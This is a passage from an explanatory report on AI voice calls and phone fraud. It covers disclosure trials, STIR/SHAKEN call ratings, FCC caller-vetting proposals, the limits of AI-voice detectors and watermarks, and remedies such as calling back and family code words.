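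Disclosure led some truck drivers to drop out of the call but did not detectably reduce interest in the platform's loads, so those drivers saved a minute and the company lost almost nothing. In debt collection, it is less clear whether the lender's loss benefits the borrower. A borrower who doesn't feel bound by a promise to a machine may avoid committing money she needs for rent, but she may also pay more in late fees.

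The penalty also gives companies a reason not to disclose unless everyone has to. A lender that discloses voluntarily loses sales to rivals that don't, while a legal duty puts them all in the same position. Disclosure still doesn't prove that a caller is honest, even if it loses a seller most of its sales, because a scammer who discloses would presumably lose victims in the same way.

Companies can also make up for lost responses and sales by calling more people. At the response rates in the truck trial, the platform would need about 15% more calls with a disclosure to get the same number of responses. At the purchase rates in the sales trial, the lender would need about five times as many calls to make the same number of sales. That would be unaffordable with human callers but might not be with AI callers. Unless consent rules limit how many calls a company can make, a disclosure rule could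 then inform people better about each call but also lead to more unwanted calls.

Hanging up after a disclosure is an informed choice only if the person could talk to a human instead. In the interview trial, 22% of the applicants who could choose asked for a human, but only 5% of those assigned to the AI refused to talk to it. So roughly one applicant in six would have preferred a human but did the AI interview when there was no alternative. Counting hang-ups after a disclosure therefore understates how many people would rather talk to a person. A company would learn more about what people want by offering to transfer them to a human, as Duplex did in 2018.

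## Ways to verify who is calling

An AI disclosure doesn't show who is responsible for a call, so the person who answers needs other evidence, preferably from a source the caller doesn't control. Phone companies can supply some of it.

### How phone companies sign a call

US phone companies, or carriers, use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to show whether the number on the screen is genuine. When a pharmacy calls a customer who uses a different carrier, the pharmacy's carrier writes a short digital record containing the displayed number and a rating of how much the carrier knows about the caller. It signs the record with a key that only it holds.

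The signed record travels with the call, and any carriers in between must pass it on unaltered. The customer's carrier then fetches a matching public key, which it can use to check the signature but not to create one. If anyone has changed the number on the way, the check fails.

The ratings are called A, B and C:

| Level | What the carrier vouches for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | It knows its customer and has verified the customer's link to the number | The pharmacy calls from a number that the carrier assigned to it |
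| B | It knows its customer but hasn't verified the link to the number | The pharmacy got the number from another company |
| C | It knows neither | The call entered the US from a foreign network |

A carrier needs a digital certificate to sign calls and must renew it regularly. According to the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), an industry body called the Governance Authority sets the conditions for getting and losing a certificate.

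The customer's carrier can use the rating to help decide whether to put the call through, label it as spam or block it. The carrier may also show a check mark for an A-level call. According to the FCC's *Ninth Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2025), the mark may appear while the phone rings, during the call, only in the call log afterwards, or not at all, depending on the handset. Someone deciding whether to answer may therefore not see it in time.

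### Why a signed call can still be a scam

A fraudster can get an A-level rating without faking his number. He opens an account, rents a number and calls from it, and his carrier correctly vouches that the number is his. He then claims to work for the customer's bank. The rating doesn't cover whether what he says is true or whether the voice is an AI.

Some carriers also give the top rating when they shouldn't, as Lingo did with the fake Biden calls. The American Bankers Association analysed 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had an A or B rating. Any A rating on these calls was wrong, but a B rating may have been correct because carriers can give one without verifying the caller's right to use the number.

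The carrier signing a call often knows little about the caller. The caller may have gotten the number from another company, or the carrier may deal only with a reseller whose own customers include other resellers. The FCC believes fraudsters exploit these gaps. In SIM box fraud, they route calls through a device full of ordinary mobile SIM cards, so the calls seem to come from real subscribers. TNS, a company that sells call analysis to carriers, cites this as an example of how fraudsters have undermined trust in the ratings.

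Signatures also get lost when a call crosses older equipment, because the system works only on networks that use internet technology. TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, suspected in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from October 2025* (2025) that some carriers deliberately use older links to hide which calls they signed.

### How many calls carry a signature

TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) covers calls received by hundreds of phone companies that use its software. Of these calls, 54.8% arrived with a signature, the highest share the company had recorded. An A rating was given to 33.8% of calls, up from 25.2% the previous October, while 5.7% had a B and 8.0% a C. TransNexus doesn't explain why the three ratings add up to only 47.5% when 54.8% of calls were signed.

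TNS (2025) found that 84% of calls between the biggest US carriers were signed in the first half of 2025, compared with 21% of calls from other carriers. A missing signature is weak evidence of fraud because many honest customers of small carriers make unsigned calls.

The ratings carry some information. TransNexus identified 1.6% of A-level calls as robocalls, compared with 3.8% of B-level calls, 7.8% of C-level calls and 3.2% overall. If scams followed the same pattern, an A rating would lower the chance of a scam in the invented example from 20% to about 11%, and a C rating would raise it to about 39%. At the stakes assumed there, the person should stay on the line for an A-rated call and hang up on a C-rated one.

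But robocalls aren't the same as scams, and a scammer has more reason than a pharmacy to look for a carrier that gives A ratings easily. Among the ten carriers with the highest share of robocalls, 71% of signed calls had an A rating. Numeracle, which sells caller verification, told the FCC that 48% of illegal calls had one. If that means 48% of all illegal calls, an A rating is a warning sign, because only about a third of all calls have one. If it means 48% of illegal calls with a rating, an A is mildly reassuring, because about 70% of rated calls have one.

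A low rating can also hurt honest callers. Convo provides a service in which deaf people sign to an interpreter by video and the interpreter speaks to the person called. Convo worries that these calls may get a C rating and that carriers may then block them or mark them as spam.

### Showing a verified name

Even when a number is genuine, the person called still has to work out whose it is. For decades, carriers have looked up callers' names in databases that match names to numbers, but the databases are often inaccurate, and some callers enter misleading names to get more people to answer.

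In October 2025 the FCC proposed that carriers that show customers a call's A rating must also show a verified name. The caller's carrier would have to take reasonable steps to check the name. The FCC is considering a standard called Rich Call Data, which adds information to the signed record, such as a logo and the reason for the call. The pharmacy's customer might then see "prescription ready" before she answers.

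The proposed duty applies only to carriers that choose to show the rating. A carrier that found verified names too expensive could drop the check mark instead, and its customers would learn less than they do now.

Verifying callers' names would stop a fraudster from displaying a real bank's name, provided the carrier checked properly. It wouldn't stop him from registering a company with a name like "Card Security Services". He could also call without displaying a name, and people would have little reason to distrust such calls until most honest callers displayed one.

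In the same notice, the FCC asked whether to loosen another rule on caller identification. *Look Who's Calling* (Hutnik and Wainwright, 2025) explains that the number given in a recorded or AI-voiced sales message must currently let people ask the caller not to ring again. Under the change, the number would only have to tell people who is calling.

### Vetting the callers and their carriers

All of these signals depend on carriers knowing their customers. They are already required to, but Carr complained in April 2026 that some "do the bare minimum (or worse)". That month the FCC proposed stricter vetting, with penalties for each illegal call. According to *Beyond the Banners* (Christensen, 2026), carriers would collect a customer's legal name, physical address, official identification and a second phone number. They would check again after warning signs such as a sudden surge in calls or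 payment in cryptocurrency, and keep the records for up to four years after the customer left.

Vetting customers makes it harder for fraudsters to get phone service and easier for investigators to find them. But a fraudster can pay somebody else to open the account, and the identity documents that carriers store are a target for thieves. Carriers also have a conflict of interest, because they earn money from the calls they are supposed to refuse.

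A proposal from May 2026 would therefore require the next carriers in the call path to investigate any company that passes them calls, monitor its traffic, and cut it off if it is likely to be a source of illegal calls. This looks practical because illegal calls are concentrated among a few carriers. ZipDX, a conferencing company that studies robocalls, found that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it analysed, while nearly 11,000 companies were registered in the FCC's robocall database. The FCC would also specify when each rating is allowed, so that carriers could no longer blame vague standards for wrong ratings.

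In July 2026 the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) proposed to make it harder for bad carriers to enter the database or return after removal. Other carriers must stop accepting calls from a removed company, which makes removal a stronger sanction than a fine that the Justice Department may never collect. Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026) reports that on 13 November the FCC cut off eight companies that had ignored requests to trace calls, and gave the rest of the industry two days to comply.

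### Labelling foreign calls

In its October 2025 notice, the FCC also proposed labeling calls from abroad. The carrier that brings a call into the US would label it, the carriers in between would pass the label on, and the customer's phone would display the label. The FCC also asked about giving foreign calls their own area code.

The label would help when a caller's story depends on where he is. If a caller claims to be a grandson in a local jail, a foreign label is good evidence against him, and it could have warned people about the calls that prosecutors say came from Montreal. It is weaker evidence against a caller who claims to be a bank clerk, because many honest companies use foreign call centres that display a US number. The carrier at the border also may not know where a call began, and a fraudster who routes calls into the network through a SIM box in the US could avoid the label.

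The proposals had reached these stages by December 2026:

| Measure | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Verified names and foreign-call labels | October 2025 | Comments closed in February 2026, apparently no final rule |
| Stricter vetting of customers | April 2026 | Proposed |
| Vetting of other carriers, stricter ratings | May 2026 | Proposed |
| Stricter robocall database | July 2026 | Proposed, with suggestions from 49 attorneys general |
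| New certifications for internet phone companies that get US numbers directly | November 2026 | Adopted |

The adopted rule governs who can obtain numbers. On the day it passed, the FCC also barred China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from getting US numbers directly (Mack, 2026, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*). Fraudsters can also buy numbers from resellers, and most of the FCC's robocall investigations have involved resold numbers, according to CyberScoop's *FCC pushes new rules to crack down on robocallers, foreign call centers* (2026). Some companies use each number only once, which defeats blocking and makes a caller's record useless. The FCC has proposed to address both practices, but that work also appears unfinished.

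### Detecting AI voices automatically

Software can also examine the voice itself. A detector trained on many human and AI recordings scores each new stretch of speech for how artificial it seems. It can run in the carrier's network or on the phone. Whoever runs it chooses the score that triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more fakes but raises more false alarms, a trade-off that human listeners also face.

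Detectors of AI-generated voices do much worse outside the laboratory. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Chandra and colleagues collected fakes circulating online and found that openly available audio detectors scored 48% lower on a standard measure of accuracy than in older tests. Fraudsters can also easily degrade a recording by replaying it through a loudspeaker. In *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025), Müller, Kawa and colleagues re-recorded clips this way, which raised the best detector's error rate from 4.7% to 18.2%. Retraining it for such recordings lowered the rate only to 11%. The error rate is measured at the setting where the share of fakes missed equals the share of real voices wrongly flagged. The test resembles a fraudster playing a cloned voice from a laptop into a phone, though a real call would also compress the sound, which could make detection harder.

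Even a perfect detector of AI voices would miss most of the scams in the example of 100 unknown calls, because most of the scammers are human. A detector with an 18.2% error rate would flag about 11 of the 14 AI voices and 16 of the 86 human ones. Blocking the flagged calls would stop about 7 of the 20 scams, along with 20 honest calls.

Errors can also affect people whose voices really are artificial. A man who has lost his speech to motor neurone disease may phone his bank using software that reads out what he types. The bank would be wrong to treat him as a fraudster just because its detector correctly flags his voice as artificial. It could let him register his synthetic voice in advance or prove his identity another way, but he has neither option when a stranger's phone silently blocks his call.

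Google's optional scam detection software for Pixel phones instead analyses the conversation on the device and warns the user about patterns typical of fraud, such as a supposed bank asking for gift cards. This fits the problem better because human fraudsters have to make the same requests as those using AI voices. However, a cautious fraudster can spread the requests over several calls, and a real bank's questions may sometimes trigger a warning.

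### Watermarks and robotic voices

Speech software can add an audio watermark, a pattern too faint to hear, to its output. A detector that knows the pattern can recognise the voice as artificial, with far fewer false alarms than software that looks for flaws in the voice. The EU requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, which encourages watermarking, but a watermark helps on a call only if it survives transmission over the phone line and the phone checks for it.

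Audio watermarks are fragile. In *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?* (2025), Wen and colleagues reproduced nine watermarking methods and found that none withstood all 22 kinds of distortion and attack they tested. A fraudster can also use a downloadable model that adds no watermark. A missing watermark therefore does not prove that a voice is human, and finding one shows only that the voice came from software whose maker adds watermarks.

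OriginStory, one of the winners of the FTC's 2024 contest for ideas against voice cloning, uses a microphone that detects physical signs that a person is speaking and marks the recording as human. It would not catch fraudsters who speak for themselves, and it would not verify callers who can speak only through a computer.

Security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan proposed in 2025 that AI voices should sound robotic. They suggested using a ring modulator, an effect that film and television producers once used to make actors sound like machines. It multiplies the voice by a low, steady tone of perhaps 30 to 80 cycles a second. With a 50-cycle tone, a part of the voice at 200 cycles becomes two parts, at 150 and 250, which gives the speech a metallic buzz.

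A buzz added to AI voices, like a tone that sounded throughout the call, would reach people who missed a spoken disclosure. A restaurant like Bouchon Racine also wouldn't have to ask whether a caller was an AI. Schneier and Raghavan accept that scammers won't comply, but expect most AI voices to come from a few large companies that could add the buzz for everyone.

Requiring AI voices to buzz would hurt honest callers. Truck drivers were less likely to respond to a plain AI voice than to one with human touches, and people in Ofcom's survey gave a robotic voice as a reason to suspect fraud. If only honest callers followed the rule, people would hang up on them rather than on fraudsters. The rule would also need an exemption for people who speak through software, some of whom have worked hard to recreate their old voices.

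### Hanging up and calling back

The recipient of a call can avoid most of these difficulties by hanging up and calling a number she already has. If her bank answers, she knows she is talking to the bank, whatever the first caller's number, rating or voice. The method works against both human and AI fraudsters, and it doesn't depend on their honesty or on her ability to judge a voice.

Calling back does not verify a caller if the person uses a number the fraudster supplied, as those who called back in the Arizona State University experiment did. Searching online for a bank's number carries a similar risk, because fraudsters post fake ones. On some older landlines, a fraudster who stays on the line can keep the connection open and play a dial tone, so it is safer to call back from another phone. Malicious Android apps have also redirected calls meant for banks to fraudsters.

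Some organisations make the check easier. People in the UK can reach most of the big banks by dialling a single number, 159. The British bank Monzo shows in its app whether it is on the phone to the customer, who can check in seconds without hanging up. A fraudster can't change that screen without breaking into the account or the phone.

### Family code words

Calling back also works when the caller claims to be a relative, as it did for Sharon Brightwell's family. But the real relative may not answer, and the caller may have already explained why, for example by claiming that the police took the relative's phone.

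Family members can agree on a code word in person and ask for it whenever one of them gets an emergency call. The FBI has recommended this since December 2024. Cloning a relative's voice doesn't reveal the word, so a correct answer is strong evidence of who is calling, as long as the word has stayed secret. It shouldn't be a pet's name or a street that appears on social media, and nobody should write it in a message that a hacker could read.

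A family code word works only if people remember it. A frightened parent may forget to ask for it, and a real daughter who has just crashed her car may forget the word. A fraudster can exploit this by crying instead of answering, or by quickly passing the phone to a "lawyer". If the caller doesn't give the word, the safe response is to end the call and try to reach the daughter or someone near her, which delays a real daughter by a few minutes. No one seems to have tested how often families remember a code word under this kind of pressure, so the case for using one is based on reasoning.

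### Which remedies bind dishonest callers

A remedy binds dishonest callers if it works without their cooperation. Several of those proposed for AI voices don't.

| Remedy | What it shows | Whose cooperation it needs | Binds dishonest callers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI disclosure | The voice is an AI | The caller's | No |
| Robotic voice or watermark | The voice is an AI | The software maker's | No, they can use other software |
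| A-level signature | A carrier vouches for the number | The caller's carrier's | Partly, they can seek out a lax carrier |
| Verified name | A carrier has checked the name | The caller's carrier's | Partly, they can call without one |
| Carrier vetting | Nothing directly to the person called | All carriers' | Partly, it raises their costs |
| Foreign-call label | The call came from abroad | The carrier at the border's | Mostly, unless they hide the origin |
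| AI-voice detector | The voice is probably an AI | Nobody's on the caller's side | Only those who use AI voices |
| Calling a known number | Who is on the new call | Nobody's on the caller's side | Yes |
| Code word | The caller knows the word | The family's | Yes, while the word is secret |
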